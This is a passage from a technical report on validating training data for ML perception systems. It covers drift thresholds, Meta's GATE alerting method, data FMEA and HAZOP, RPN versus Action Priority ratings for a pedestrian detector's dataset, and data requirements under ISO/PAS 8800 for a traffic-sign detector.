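*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. For the batch with 18% night frames, it is 0.010. Some tools instead report the square root, which NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods* calls the Jensen–Shannon distance. For this batch, that would be 0.10. A threshold therefore can't be interpreted unless the engineer also states which measure it applies to.

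The two measures can also rank changes differently:

| Change in the batch | L-infinity distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 18% night frames instead of 30% | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| No night frames instead of 30% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 20 towns with 5% of frames each; ten fall to 1% and ten rise to 9% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.05 on the L-infinity distance catches both shortages of night frames but misses the shift between towns, which involves 40% of the frames. The same threshold on the Jensen–Shannon divergence catches the shift between towns but misses the batch with 18% night frames. Google Cloud's default threshold of 0.3 for both measures would miss all three changes. Users can set a separate threshold for each column, and should do so for safety-related columns.

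Whether a check triggers an alert also depends on the baseline. Suppose the maker already has 100,000 images, 30% of them taken at night, and then adds batches of 10,000 with 18% each. Comparing each batch with the specification triggers an alert every time. Comparing it with the previous batch triggers an alert only for the first, because each later batch resembles the one before it. If the maker checks only the accumulated dataset, the alert comes with the eighth batch, when the share of night images falls to 24.7%.

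### Batch size, threshold and false alarms

Even if the crews record exactly the right mix in the long run, the share in any one batch varies by chance. For *n* independent frames and a true night share of 30%, the standard error of the measured share is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*)

which is 4.6 percentage points for 100 frames and 1.4 for 1,000. The table shows approximately how often a sound batch would trigger an alert.

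| Independent frames in the batch | Threshold 0.02 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 28% | 3% |
| 400 | 38% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 0.06% | Almost 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger shortages go undetected. With a threshold of 0.05, a process whose true rate of night frames is 25% triggers an alert only about half the time, even with large batches.

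Frames from one drive are not independent, so the first row of the table applies to a batch of 10,000 frames from 100 short drives. At a threshold of 0.05, an engineer who counted frames would expect almost no false alarms, but more than a quarter of sound batches would trigger one. The batch with 18% night frames would still be worth investigating, because chance would produce a gap that large in only about 1% of batches of 100 drives.

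A statistical test for any difference has the opposite problem of being too sensitive. NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* warns that the chi-square test gives false positives depending on sample size. With 100,000 independent frames, the test would almost always flag a true share of 29% as significantly different from 30%, although the difference hardly matters for training.

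False alarms also add up across columns. If a table has 200 independent columns and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of sound batches will trigger at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). In *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues therefore call for checks that are both fast and well calibrated.

### Alert fatigue at Meta

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Meta, where models retrain every few hours or days on tables with tens of thousands of columns. At first, engineers received an alert whenever the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30%. So many of the alerts were false alarms that the engineers silenced them. Some tuned the thresholds by hand, which helped but took a lot of effort, and eventually they abandoned the method. In an FMEA, a control like this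 would deserve a poor detection rating even though the software worked as designed.

Meta already had schema checks, which Shankar and colleagues call "necessary but not sufficient". They wanted alerts only for defects that would make a retrained model worse. Blocking too many batches leaves the model in use out of date, while blocking too few lets a broken model replace a good one. Testing the retrained model may not help, because the held-out records usually have the same fault.

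The GATE method first groups columns that tend to change together. For example, a table might have separate columns for whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds, and one bug could affect all three. GATE then computes six statistics per column, including the mean and the share of filled-in values, and expresses each as a number of standard deviations from its average over the past week. It averages these within each group and compares the results with those from individual earlier days. A quiet Sunday can therefore match earlier Sundays instead of looking abnormal after a busy Saturday.

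The team tested GATE on about a month of data from each of two Instagram pipelines. They compared methods by precision, the share of alerts that corresponded to real drops in performance, with the threshold set to catch 90% of those drops. The best method's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier method on the first pipeline and 1.3 times on the second. The second pipeline left less room for improvement because 44–59% of its days counted as failures, depending on the definition, so an alert every day would have been right about half the time. On the first pipeline, the result under the strictest definition is based on only about five failure days.

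Shankar and colleagues report that GATE reduced alert fatigue, but their evidence is an account of on-call work rather than a count of alerts. In one case, engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a performance drop. Most of the model's more than 10,000 columns had at least one abnormal statistic, but GATE's most abnormal group consisted mostly of audio columns, which pointed to an audio bug. GATE also needed at least a week of past data before its alerts were meaningful.

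For numeric columns, the team found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave many false alarms. The Wasserstein distance, which adds up the gap across the whole range of values, did better. They say a few outliers can greatly increase the largest gap. In the standard test, however, changing 1% of the records can change that gap by at most 0.01, so the result may partly reflect how the team implemented the test.

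### Images and sensor logs

A schema check can confirm that an image file opens and has the right size and number of colour channels. Most other rules have to apply to the image's metadata. Abbaspour and colleagues list properties that driving datasets commonly specify, including country, weather, lighting, road type and a minimum number of different traffic lights or signs. Each can become a rule for a metadata column.

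The metadata may be wrong too, and checking columns against each other can reveal errors. For example, software can calculate the sun's position from the time and place of a recording. If the sun was high but the light column contains "unlit night", either the tag or the clock is wrong.

In their analysis of the validation step, Schmitt and colleagues recommend schema checks for structure and type, automatic detection of outliers, missing values and duplicates, and continuous monitoring. They also include projection errors, which occur when data from one sensor land in the wrong place on another sensor's image. For the car maker's recordings, the rules might include these:

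| Data | Possible rule | Fault that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Image times | Consecutive images are 100 ms apart, give or take 10 ms | A clock that is wrong by a constant amount |
| Camera and lidar times | Each image has a lidar measurement within 10 ms | Time stamps that match although one sensor's clock is 100 ms off |
| Calibration | The camera angle is within 0.2° of its value on the previous drive | An angle that was wrong from the first drive |

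Detecting the faults in the last column requires inspecting the contents, for example by projecting lidar points onto images recorded while the car was moving.

The maker could also compute embeddings of the images, much like word embeddings, and compare each new batch with earlier ones. A large change might reveal fog, a smeared lens or an unfamiliar camera that no column records, but the alert would not identify the cause. Shankar and colleagues rejected a different method, which combines columns into new numbers, partly because engineers could not tell from its alerts which column had broken. The maker could attach the most unusual images to each alert to help engineers find the cause. It would also do better to compute the embeddings with a network other than its own detector, which may have learned to treat people in dark clothes as background.

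### What a schema check can detect

Schelter and colleagues distinguish syntactic from semantic accuracy. If a product is red, the entry "blue" in its colour column is syntactically accurate, because blue is a colour, but semantically wrong. The entry "XL" is wrong in both senses. A schema check tests syntactic accuracy. A box labelled "pedestrian" around a lamp post therefore passes, because its class is permitted and its corners are valid. The check also can't detect that a pedestrian is missing a box, because there is no entry to check.

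Batch-level statistics can sometimes reveal wrong labels indirectly. If annotators suddenly start missing people at night, the average number of bounding boxes per night image falls. But if they have missed them in every batch, the average stays constant and triggers no alert.

In the table below, "added metadata" means information that a team has to record or compute beyond the image files and their labels.

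| Defect class | Does a schema check detect it? | What the check needs, and what still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Only with added metadata | Tags for light, weather and other conditions, with a minimum for each combination. A condition that nobody listed still passes. |
| Selection bias | Only with added metadata | Tags, and the true proportions in use. Selection that depends on something unrecorded still passes. |
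| Systematic label error | No, if the labels are well formed | The check catches forbidden class names and impossible boxes. Finding the rest takes relabelling or a search for label errors. |
| Duplicate records | Yes for exact copies; near-duplicates only with added metadata | A rule that file contents are unique finds exact copies. Near-duplicates require a perceptual hash for each image. |
| Leakage | Only with added metadata | The place, drive and person for each record, with a rule that none appears in both training and test data. An input that will be unavailable in use still passes unless an engineer has marked it. |
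| Corrupted record | Yes, if a value breaks a rule on type, range or completeness | Timing faults require time stamps. A believable wrong value, such as 49 feet recorded as 49 metres, still passes. |
| Stale record | Only with added metadata | The capture date, map date and version of the labelling rules. A change in the world that nobody recorded still passes. |

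## Writing dataset defects as failure-mode rows

A schema check enforces only the rules that somebody has written, so a team also needs a way to anticipate defects before it collects any data. Safety analysts have adapted FMEA for this in two ways. Some enter the dataset as the item in the table and list how it could be unfit for its use. Others analyse the steps that produce the dataset.

### The dataset as the item

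Carter, Chan and colleagues propose a data FMEA for aviation software in the Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023). The analysts start from the hazards of the whole system, the data requirements and the planned data sources. For each source and feature, they work out how the data could fail and how that would affect the model. They do this before the team chooses its sources, so that it collects the most safety-critical features first.

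Once the dataset exists, the team compares it with the table. The team can fill a gap with synthetic data or put a requirement on another part of the system to compensate. If a gap remains, the team reports it to the certification authority.

Carter and colleagues take their example table from CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of hazards for computer vision, rather than working through a training set of their own. They propose adding the expected effect on the model and, where there is enough data to estimate it, the probability of that effect.

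In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, analysts divide a system into parts, list the parameters that describe each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". Experts then discuss what each combination could mean. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in general. They followed information from the scene to the program's output and divided this path into seven locations: light sources, the medium (such as air or fog), single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They counted anything that loses information along the path as a hazard.

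The seven locations have 52 parameters, and the team used 17 guide words, which gives 884 combinations. Some had no sensible meaning and others had several, so the first version of the list contained 947 entries. For example, applying "less" to the camera's exposure means the sensor captures less light and dark details disappear. An analyst using this entry for the pedestrian detector would ask about people in dark coats. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine experts a year. The list has since grown to 1,469 entries, according to Carter and colleagues.

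### Existing datasets against the checklist

Zendel and colleagues tested the 947-entry version on stereo vision, which estimates distances from two cameras. Six experts judged 552 entries irrelevant to the task and 106 impossible to check from the images alone. They searched three public test datasets for the hazards in the remaining 289.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
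|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI had more than eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards, so the number of images is a poor measure of variety. The percentages are unfairly low for the two Middlebury datasets, however, because the list covered both indoor rooms and roads in snow, fog and rain, while Middlebury shows only indoor scenes.

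The experts also marked where each hazard appeared, and the team ran six stereo programs on the images. In all 18 combinations of program and dataset, the error rate was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the marked areas as in the whole images. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as the whole images, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. The KITTI results are the least reliable because KITTI's reference distances, measured by a laser scanner, cover only 46% of all pixels and 37% of those in the marked areas.

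Zendel and colleagues explain that reflections and very dark materials disturb the laser scanner too. The car maker should therefore test whether lidar can find people in dark coats before relying on it to reveal missing boxes. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel (2023) warns more generally that adding a lidar may not make a system as robust as its designers hope.

A later study, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, used an improved checklist and compared five stereo datasets. It found that the datasets lacked many difficult situations that occur in normal operation, according to Zendel's summary in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023).

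CV-HAZOP works well for finding coverage gaps and some kinds of image corruption. But none of its seven locations is an annotator, a script that splits the data, or a store of old labels, so an analyst who used it alone would probably not write rows for the detector's missing boxes or for leakage.

### Guide words for data

*Data Safety Guidance*, from the professional network the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2024), lists 23 properties that data of any kind may need, such as completeness, consistency and timeliness. It gives each property a set of guide words for the ways it can be lost. The table applies some of these guide words to the detector's dataset, though other pairings are possible.

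| Property | Guide word | What an analyst could ask | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Insufficient | Are there too few people on unlit roads? | Coverage gap |
| Fidelity | Incorrect | Does the mix of scenes differ from real traffic? | Selection bias |
| Completeness | Partial loss | Do some people in the images have no box? | Systematic label error |
| Intended destination | Multiple | Did one drive go to both the training and test sets? | Leakage |
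| Consistency | Too early | Does the lidar measure before the camera takes its picture? | Corrupted record |
| Timeliness | Partial loss | Did annotators label some images under old rules? | Stale record |

Guide words help a team find only the failures they bring to mind. The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes a HAZOP in 2020 whose facilitator noticed that the team, working from an earlier edition, had missed two failure modes. One was an overload of data. The other was a system correctly rejecting bad data for a long time. The club added a property it calls "Goldilocks", meaning neither too much nor too little data.

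Prolonged rejection could also harm the detector's dataset. If a validation rule blocked every batch from one recording car for three months, it would keep that car's bad records out. But if no other car drove country roads at night, the dataset would gain no night-time data from those roads during that period, leaving a coverage gap.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), a major rewrite, keeps substantially the same process and includes clarity among the properties.

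### The process as the item

The ML FMEA by Schmitt and colleagues is a process FMEA, so it starts from the steps of the work rather than from the data. Five of its eleven steps deal with data: collecting data requests, and collecting, ingesting, validating and preprocessing the data. The other six are training, tuning, analysing, deploying and validating the model, and analysing feedback from its use.

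The team does not have to start with an empty table. Schmitt and colleagues have already filled in the steps, failure modes, possible causes and known controls. Users add the effects, ratings, actions and the person responsible. In the preprocessing step, the failure mode is "insufficient data preprocessing", and three guide words lead to three causes:

| Guide word | Prefilled cause | Prefilled control |
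|---|---|---|
| Missing | Poor handling of missing values | Standardise data cleaning |
| Incorrect | Wrong normalisation or scaling | Automate feature engineering |
| Too little | Inadequate feature engineering | Document transformations |

The first control addresses its cause, but the others may not. Automation can apply a wrong scale to every record, and documentation makes inadequate features easier to trace without improving them. Prefilled entries save time, but a team still has to check that each control would work.

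The steps also omit annotation and data splitting. Schmitt and colleagues mention label errors only in an example of data cleaning, and they don't warn about test sets that depend on other data until the tenth step, after deployment. A team that labels images by hand should add steps for annotation and splitting, and should not treat the numbering as a schedule.

### The problem of level

The 2,000 boxes missing from the detector's training data go in the effect column of a table about the annotation team's work, the failure-mode column of a table about the dataset, and the cause column of a table about the detector.

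| Item or step | Cause | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Night images are too dark on the annotators' screens | Annotators overlook people in dark clothes | The dataset lacks 2,000 boxes |
| Dataset | Annotators overlook people in dark clothes | The dataset lacks 2,000 boxes | The detector misses people in dark clothes |
| Detector | The dataset lacks 2,000 boxes | The detector misses people in dark clothes | The car does not brake |

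All three rows are correct, but if a single table mixes them, the team may count one defect several times or attach a rating to the wrong event.

The ML FMEA makes it easy for two analysts to rate different things in the same row. The heading of its failure-mode column refers to the model, but its entries, such as "insufficient data preprocessing", describe a step of the work. When Schmitt and colleagues match their columns to those of an ordinary process FMEA, they match "Potential ML Pipeline Causes" to "Potential Effects of Failure". Some entries also contain both a cause and a consequence, as in "Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases". One analyst might rate how often teams handle missing values poorly, and another how often a biased model results. If one in five projects handles them poorly and a quarter of those end up with a biased model, the first analyst would be rating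 a frequency of 20% and the second a frequency of 5%.

To prevent most of this, the analysts name one item and its use before writing any rows, such as "training and test data, version 3, for the pedestrian detector". Each failure mode then has to be a fact about that item. Earlier events in the work go under causes, and later events in the detector or the car go under effects. To check a row, the analysts read it as a sentence: "Because the night images were too dark on the annotators' screens, the dataset lacks 2,000 boxes, so the car fails to brake for people in dark clothes."

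The annotation team can keep its own table, as long as it links its rows to those in the dataset table. Both tables should rate severity by the final harm to people. Otherwise the annotation team might give a missing box a severity of 2 because adding the box takes less than a minute.

### Six rows for the pedestrian detector

The rows below follow this rule, with the dataset as the item. The coverage gap listed as a cause in the detector's first FMEA row is listed here as a failure mode.

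| Defect | Cause | Failure mode of the dataset | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Crews work office hours | Too few night images | The car does not brake for people at night | Test on held-out images, few of them from night drives |
| Selection bias | Crews film empty scenes on country roads because it is convenient | Scenes without pedestrians rarely show mannequins or statues | The car brakes for a mannequin and the car behind hits it | Test on scenes from the same drives |
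| Systematic label error | Night images are too dark on the annotators' screens | 2,000 of 10,000 people at night have no box | The car does not brake for people in dark clothes | Audit of existing boxes |
| Leakage | A script splits video frames at random | Frames from one drive are in both the training and test sets | The maker releases a detector that misses people on new streets | Search for near-duplicates by image hash and location |
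| Corrupted record | The lidar measures 100 ms before the camera takes its picture | Labels place people 1.5 m too far away at 15 m/s | The car brakes late and hits a person at about 18 km/h | Sensor check on a parked car |
| Stale record | The team changed a label rule without relabelling old images | 600 of 1,000 scooter riders have no box | The car does not brake for scooter riders | Schema check on the version of the label rules |

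The ratings are illustrative. An occurrence rating of 3 means the cause is uncommon in projects like this one, and 6 means it is common.

| Defect | S | O | D | RPN | Reasons for the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 | A person may die. Most plans include some night drives, but the test has too few to expose a shortage reliably. |
| Selection bias | 6 | 6 | 6 | 216 | Injuries are more likely than deaths. Convenient routes are common, and the test shares their bias. |
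| Systematic label error | 9 | 6 | 9 | 486 | People are easy to overlook in dark images, and the audit never looks for missing boxes. |
| Leakage | 9 | 5 | 4 | 180 | The false test result can let a deadly fault through. The search finds most copies. |
| Corrupted record | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 | The car has slowed before the impact. A parked car cannot reveal a timing fault. |
| Stale record | 9 | 5 | 2 | 90 | Rules often change during a project, but the schema check catches old versions. |

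Leakage between training and test data mainly weakens the test that is used as a control in other rows. It still needs its own row because someone has to be responsible for the train-test split. Until the split is fixed, analysts should also raise the detection rating in those other rows.

### Two ways to reach 216

The coverage gap (9 × 4 × 6) and the selection bias (6 × 6 × 6) both have an RPN of 216. The coverage gap could kill a pedestrian, while the selection bias would more probably cause a rear-end collision with injuries. A team that sorted its rows by RPN would have no reason to start with the coverage gap.

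Different combinations of the three ratings often give the same RPN. The thousand possible combinations produce only 120 different RPNs. Thirteen combinations multiply to 216, with severities of 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9.

Multiplying the ratings also treats ranks as quantities. Suppose a team's scale gives an occurrence of 4 to causes that arise in one project in 100, and 2 to those that arise in one in 10,000. A fix that made a cause a hundred times rarer would only halve the RPN. Small disagreements over ratings can also change the RPN a lot. If each rating for the coverage gap could be one point too high or too low, its RPN could be anywhere from 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 to 10 × 5 × 7 = 350, a range that includes the RPNs of three of the other five rows.

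The American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the RPN with Action Priority in their joint 2019 FMEA handbook. Analysts still give the same three ratings, but they look up the combination in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and returns a high, medium or low priority. For a high priority, the team has to improve the controls or document why the existing ones are adequate. For a medium priority it should do so, and for a low one it may.

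A defect with a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 4 or 5 has high priority unless its detection rating is 1. The coverage gap is therefore high priority, while the selection bias, rated 6 for severity, occurrence and detection, is medium. The stale records are also high priority, although their RPN of 90 is the lowest of the six and would fall below a threshold of 100. The corrupted records are medium priority despite an RPN of 168. Schmitt and colleagues cite the handbook, but their template still has an RPN column.

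Action Priority also has drawbacks. It rates four of the six rows as high and does not rank them against each other. A one-point change in a rating can also change the priority. If the analysts lowered the occurrence rating of the coverage gap from 4 to 3, its priority would drop to medium. Neither method can correct a wrong rating.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance also avoids multiplication, combining severity with likelihood in a matrix instead. Analysts judge likelihood from five characteristics, including how directly the data could lead to an accident and how easily someone could detect or correct an error. The overall likelihood is the lowest that any applicable characteristic gives, so one good defence is enough to lower the result, but only if the team has put it in place. An analyst who believed that the audit of existing boxes would find missing ones could rate the label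 error as unlikely to cause harm.

For the detector, the team could reasonably start with the severity 9 rows and order them by their other ratings. The missing boxes would then come first, because they have the highest occurrence and the weakest control.

### Testing a claimed cause

The cause and effect in each row are claims, and the team can test some of them by retraining the detector with and without the defect. To test the missing boxes, it would first have people add all 2,000, working from brightened images. It would then train on three versions of the same dataset:

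1. **Complete:** all 10,000 people at night have a box.
2. **Random omissions:** the team removes 2,000 boxes chosen by lot.
3. **Original omissions:** the team removes the same 2,000 boxes that the annotators had missed.

The team keeps everything else the same, including the training settings, and trains each version several times from different random starting points. It tests all of them on separate night images whose labels it has checked just as carefully.

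Suppose the test set contains 1,000 people in dark clothes. Detectors trained on the complete labels miss 15% of them on average, those trained with a fifth of the boxes removed at random miss 18%, and those trained with the patterned omissions miss 40%. The team can conclude that the pattern of the omissions causes most of the 25-point increase. With 1,000 independent people, the sampling error of that increase is about two points, so chance in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. Without the random version, the team could not tell whether the increase came from the pattern or from having fewer labels.

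A pair of defects may do little harm separately and a lot together, or repairing either one alone may achieve little. Suppose the detector lacks both boxes and images of people in dark clothes:

| | Few images of dark figures | More images of dark figures |
|---|---|---|
| **Boxes missing** | 40% missed | 37% missed |
| **Boxes added** | 34% missed | 15% missed |

Adding boxes alone lowers the miss rate by six points and adding images alone lowers it by three, but doing both lowers it by 25. An analyst who tested each row separately might dismiss both causes as minor.

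Retraining tests the link between the dataset and the detector, but it cannot show why the boxes were missing. To find out, the team has to vary the annotation process, for example by randomly assigning annotators to two groups and giving both the same images, brightened for only one group. If both groups overlook the same people, the dark screens were probably not the cause.

Other rows need different experiments. To test a coverage gap, the team first has to record some of the missing images. To test for leaked frames, the team should compare the detector's scores on the old test set and on one from separate drives, because removing the leaked frames may hardly change how the detector performs on new streets.

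### HAZOP, fault trees and STPA

FMEA is better for recording failure modes than for discovering them or combining them, so teams often use it alongside other methods.

| Method | Where analysts start | Use for the detector's data | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Parameters and guide words | Thinking of defects that nobody has listed | Produces many entries that do not apply |
| FMEA | Items or steps and their failure modes | Recording causes, controls and who must act | Treats failures one at a time |
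| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Showing which defects have to coincide | Cannot contain loops |
| STPA | Losses, controllers and feedback | Tracing how a detector's suggestions affect its next training set | Does not rate how likely a cause is |

Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP over FMEA and fault trees because analysts can use it when they know little about a system, and because its guide words help them think of deviations. A fault tree needs an event to start from, so it would not have revealed a hazard that nobody had imagined. The drawback of HAZOP is that experts must sort the entries afterwards, and in the stereo vision test they discarded 552 of 947.

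*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022), from the University of York, describes a HAZOP-based method for perception that lets analysts choose sets of guide words to fit the task. The paper illustrates the method with a partial analysis of a road vehicle and uses the results to inform the vehicle's design and verification.

The team could use guide words to list the first FMEA rows for the detector, and reserve fault trees and STPA for rows that share a cause or feed back into each other.

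### Evidence on early detection

This work is meant to help a team find defects earlier, but the publications that introduced the methods do not measure whether it does. Schmitt and colleagues left a demonstration of the ML FMEA to a later publication. Carter and colleagues presented the data FMEA to start a discussion among safety engineers and did not try it on a project.

CV-HAZOP has the best evidence of any method described here. The stereo vision test showed that the checklist can identify situations missing from real datasets, and that many of its hazards make the task harder. But those datasets were already public, and a data FMEA should help long before a dataset is released. The test also had no comparison group, so six experts looking at the same images without a checklist might have named many of the same gaps.

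The checklist can also guide data collection. Zendel describes how the checklist's makers used it to choose images containing known hazards for WildDash, a test dataset of road scenes from around the world. Developers can use WildDash to measure how much each hazard lowers a program's performance. A team can therefore work from such a list before a dataset exists, though this example does not show how many defects the list prevented.

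The Safety-Critical Systems Club matched its data properties to 38 past incidents. In one, an Excel file cut off imported Covid-19 test results after record 65,536, which the club classifies partly as a loss of completeness. The matches suggest that the properties describe real failures, but the people who did the matching already knew what had gone wrong, and none of the incidents involved the training data of a learned model.

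A controlled trial would be more convincing. An organiser could give several teams the same dataset plan and sample records, with a dozen known defects hidden in them. Half the teams would fill in an FMEA while the others spent the same time on an ordinary review. The organiser would count the defects each team found before training. The organiser would also count false alarms, because a team that lists hundreds of possible failures will find most of the real ones by accident.

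## Deriving data requirements for perception systems

A row in an FMEA describes how a dataset could be unfit for its use, but the people who collect, label and accept the data need requirements they can check it against, such as a minimum number of encounters with pedestrians at night. A data requirement is useful if it follows from what the car has to do and someone can tell whether a dataset meets it. Several published requirements fail the second condition, because a clearly unfit dataset could meet them.

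### The chain in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in series-production road vehicles, although ISO excludes mopeds. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, summarises its rules on data and applies them to a traffic-sign detector. BSI, the British standards body, published this guide in January 2025. The rules form a chain:

1. **Safety requirement:** engineers state what the AI system must do for the vehicle to be safe.
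2. **Dataset insufficiency:** they look for properties of the dataset that could violate this requirement, and for the root causes.
3. **Countermeasure:** they decide how to prevent each insufficiency or reduce its effect.
4. **Dataset requirement:** they write down what the data must contain, or how the team must produce it.
5. **Verification:** they gather evidence that the finished dataset meets the requirement.

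The specification also requires traceability, meaning a recorded link between each dataset requirement and the safety requirements it supports. An engineer who tightens a safety requirement can then find every dataset requirement that may have to change, and a manager who wants to cancel an expensive series of night drives can see which safety requirement depends on them.

Teams may go through the chain several times, because they have to update the dataset when safety requirements change or weaknesses appear in use. If the AI system meets a requirement for only some of its inputs, its developers have to report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

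### From missed stop signs to a single score

The component in Hawkins's case finds traffic signs in camera images for an automated vehicle. The safety analysis starts from the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure, so suppose the limit is one and the vehicle meets 50 stop signs over that distance. It may then miss 2% of them. Because the camera records each sign in many frames, the engineers also work out how many detections the vehicle needs and how early it needs them to brake comfortably. This leads to three safety requirements:

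- **SR1:** the component detects stop signs on the vehicle's path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where there is one within 80 m.
- **SR2:** where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **SR3:** it places each stop sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

SR1 limits the share of frames with a miss but not how the misses are distributed across signs. Suppose every sign appears in the same number of frames. A component that found 19 of every 20 signs in every frame where they appear, and never found the twentieth, would meet SR1, but it would miss 5% of the signs, more than the 2% in the example.

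SR2 is ambiguous, so two test engineers could disagree on whether the same results satisfy it. It could mean that false detections may occur in at most 1% of frames, or that the component must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence.

Hawkins then derives two requirements for the machine-learning model from the safety requirements. MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score accounts for missed signs, false detections and the overlap between predicted and true boxes. MLR2 requires the same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

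Hawkins points out that the team has to justify that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three safety requirements. The score alone is not enough to show this. Suppose a component finds the sign in 90% of frames, misses it in the other 10%, and makes no false detections. Its average precision is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, so it meets MLR1 but misses the sign in twice as many frames as SR1 allows.

Location raises a similar problem. Hawkins wants the team to show that a box with too little overlap for the score also breaks the 1.2 m limit. The safety argument depends on the converse, that any box more than 1.2 m out of place has too little overlap. Otherwise the component could reach the score and still misplace signs by more than 1.2 m.

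### Five data requirements and their checks

The development data in the case are about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Hawkins derives five example data requirements (DR1–DR5) from MLR1 and MLR2, using the properties of relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, as Ashmore and colleagues do. The last column below gives an invented dataset that would pass the check but still be unfit.

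| Requirement | Reported check | Unfit dataset that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are sufficiently representative of the vehicle's camera | The recording camera has comparable performance and the same resolution | All images come from a camera mounted much higher |
| DR2: every sign in the images is one found on UK roads | The team removes images of other signs | Signs found only in the UK are missing |
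| DR3: each box contains the entire sign, including hidden parts | The team trains its annotators and reviews a random sample of boxes | Half of the signs have no box |
| DR4: every UK sign has the same number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife signs into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs | The merged class has almost no images of one animal |
| DR5: there are samples of each viable combination of conditions | The team examines how often conditions occur and adds synthetic images | Each combination has a single image |

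Ashmore and colleagues used German signs for a British car as their example of irrelevant data. Removing the signs that Britain does not use meets DR2, but the dataset would still lack British signs that have no German counterpart. DR4 would reveal this gap if the team counted its images for each sign on the British list instead of for the 43 classes it already had. British drivers also usually see their signs on the left and German drivers on the right, which matters because SR1 includes the sign's location. Flipping the images would correct the side but reverse the lettering. German images may still be adequate for stop signs, which look much the same in both countries, but the team could confirm this only by testing on British roads.

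Merging rare classes restores balance without adding information. Suppose five wildlife signs have 40 images each and every other sign has 200. The merged class has 200 images, but the model still has only 40 examples of each wildlife sign. This is harmless if the vehicle responds to all five in the same way, and the team should record that as its reason for merging them. The need for equal numbers is less clear, since SR1, SR2 and SR3 all concern stop signs. Hawkins accepts that the final verification data should not be balanced this way.

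DR5 is probably impossible to meet as written. The six conditions in MLR2 have 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 values, which gives 1,728 combinations. Hawkins wants the conditions present for all 43 classes of sign, which raises the total to 74,304, more than the number of images. The word "viable" reduces this total only if somebody lists the impossible combinations. In the reported check, the team found a shortage in just one condition, heavy rain. It would be more practical to require every pair of values, as in combinatorial coverage, and to add larger combinations that experts consider dangerous. The verification set in the case includes such combinations, for example an obscured sign in fog and low light.

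None of the five requirements covers leakage, although independence is one of the nine properties in ISO/PAS 8800. The team sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal tests. If several images show the same sign, it could appear in both the training and test data. People outside the development team create the final verification set, but this prevents leakage only if they use different signs.

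In the final tests, the chosen model kept a score of 0.90 up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. MLR2 covers fog from "none" to "high", and Hawkins does not state which level a haze of 0.5 represents. If it is less than "high", the model does not meet MLR2. The team could then collect more foggy images, change the model, or ask the vehicle team to restrict driving in fog, an option Hawkins mentions.

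### Gaps in SMIRK's traceability matrix

The SMIRK team adapted most of its requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020), replacing the word "sufficient" in the completeness requirements to make them more specific. The team also followed AMLAS, a University of York method described in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025). Hawkins co-wrote all three York publications, so the similarity between the BSI case and SMIRK is weak evidence that other engineers would arrive at the same requirements.

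SMIRK's label requirements are stricter than DR3 because they also limit how large each box can be and require a correct label for every pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues use a traceability matrix with a row for each safety requirement on the machine-learning component and a column for each data requirement. A mark means that the data requirement at least partly addresses the safety requirement. For example, the 50 cm limit on position errors has marks for the range of distances in the data and for all three label requirements.

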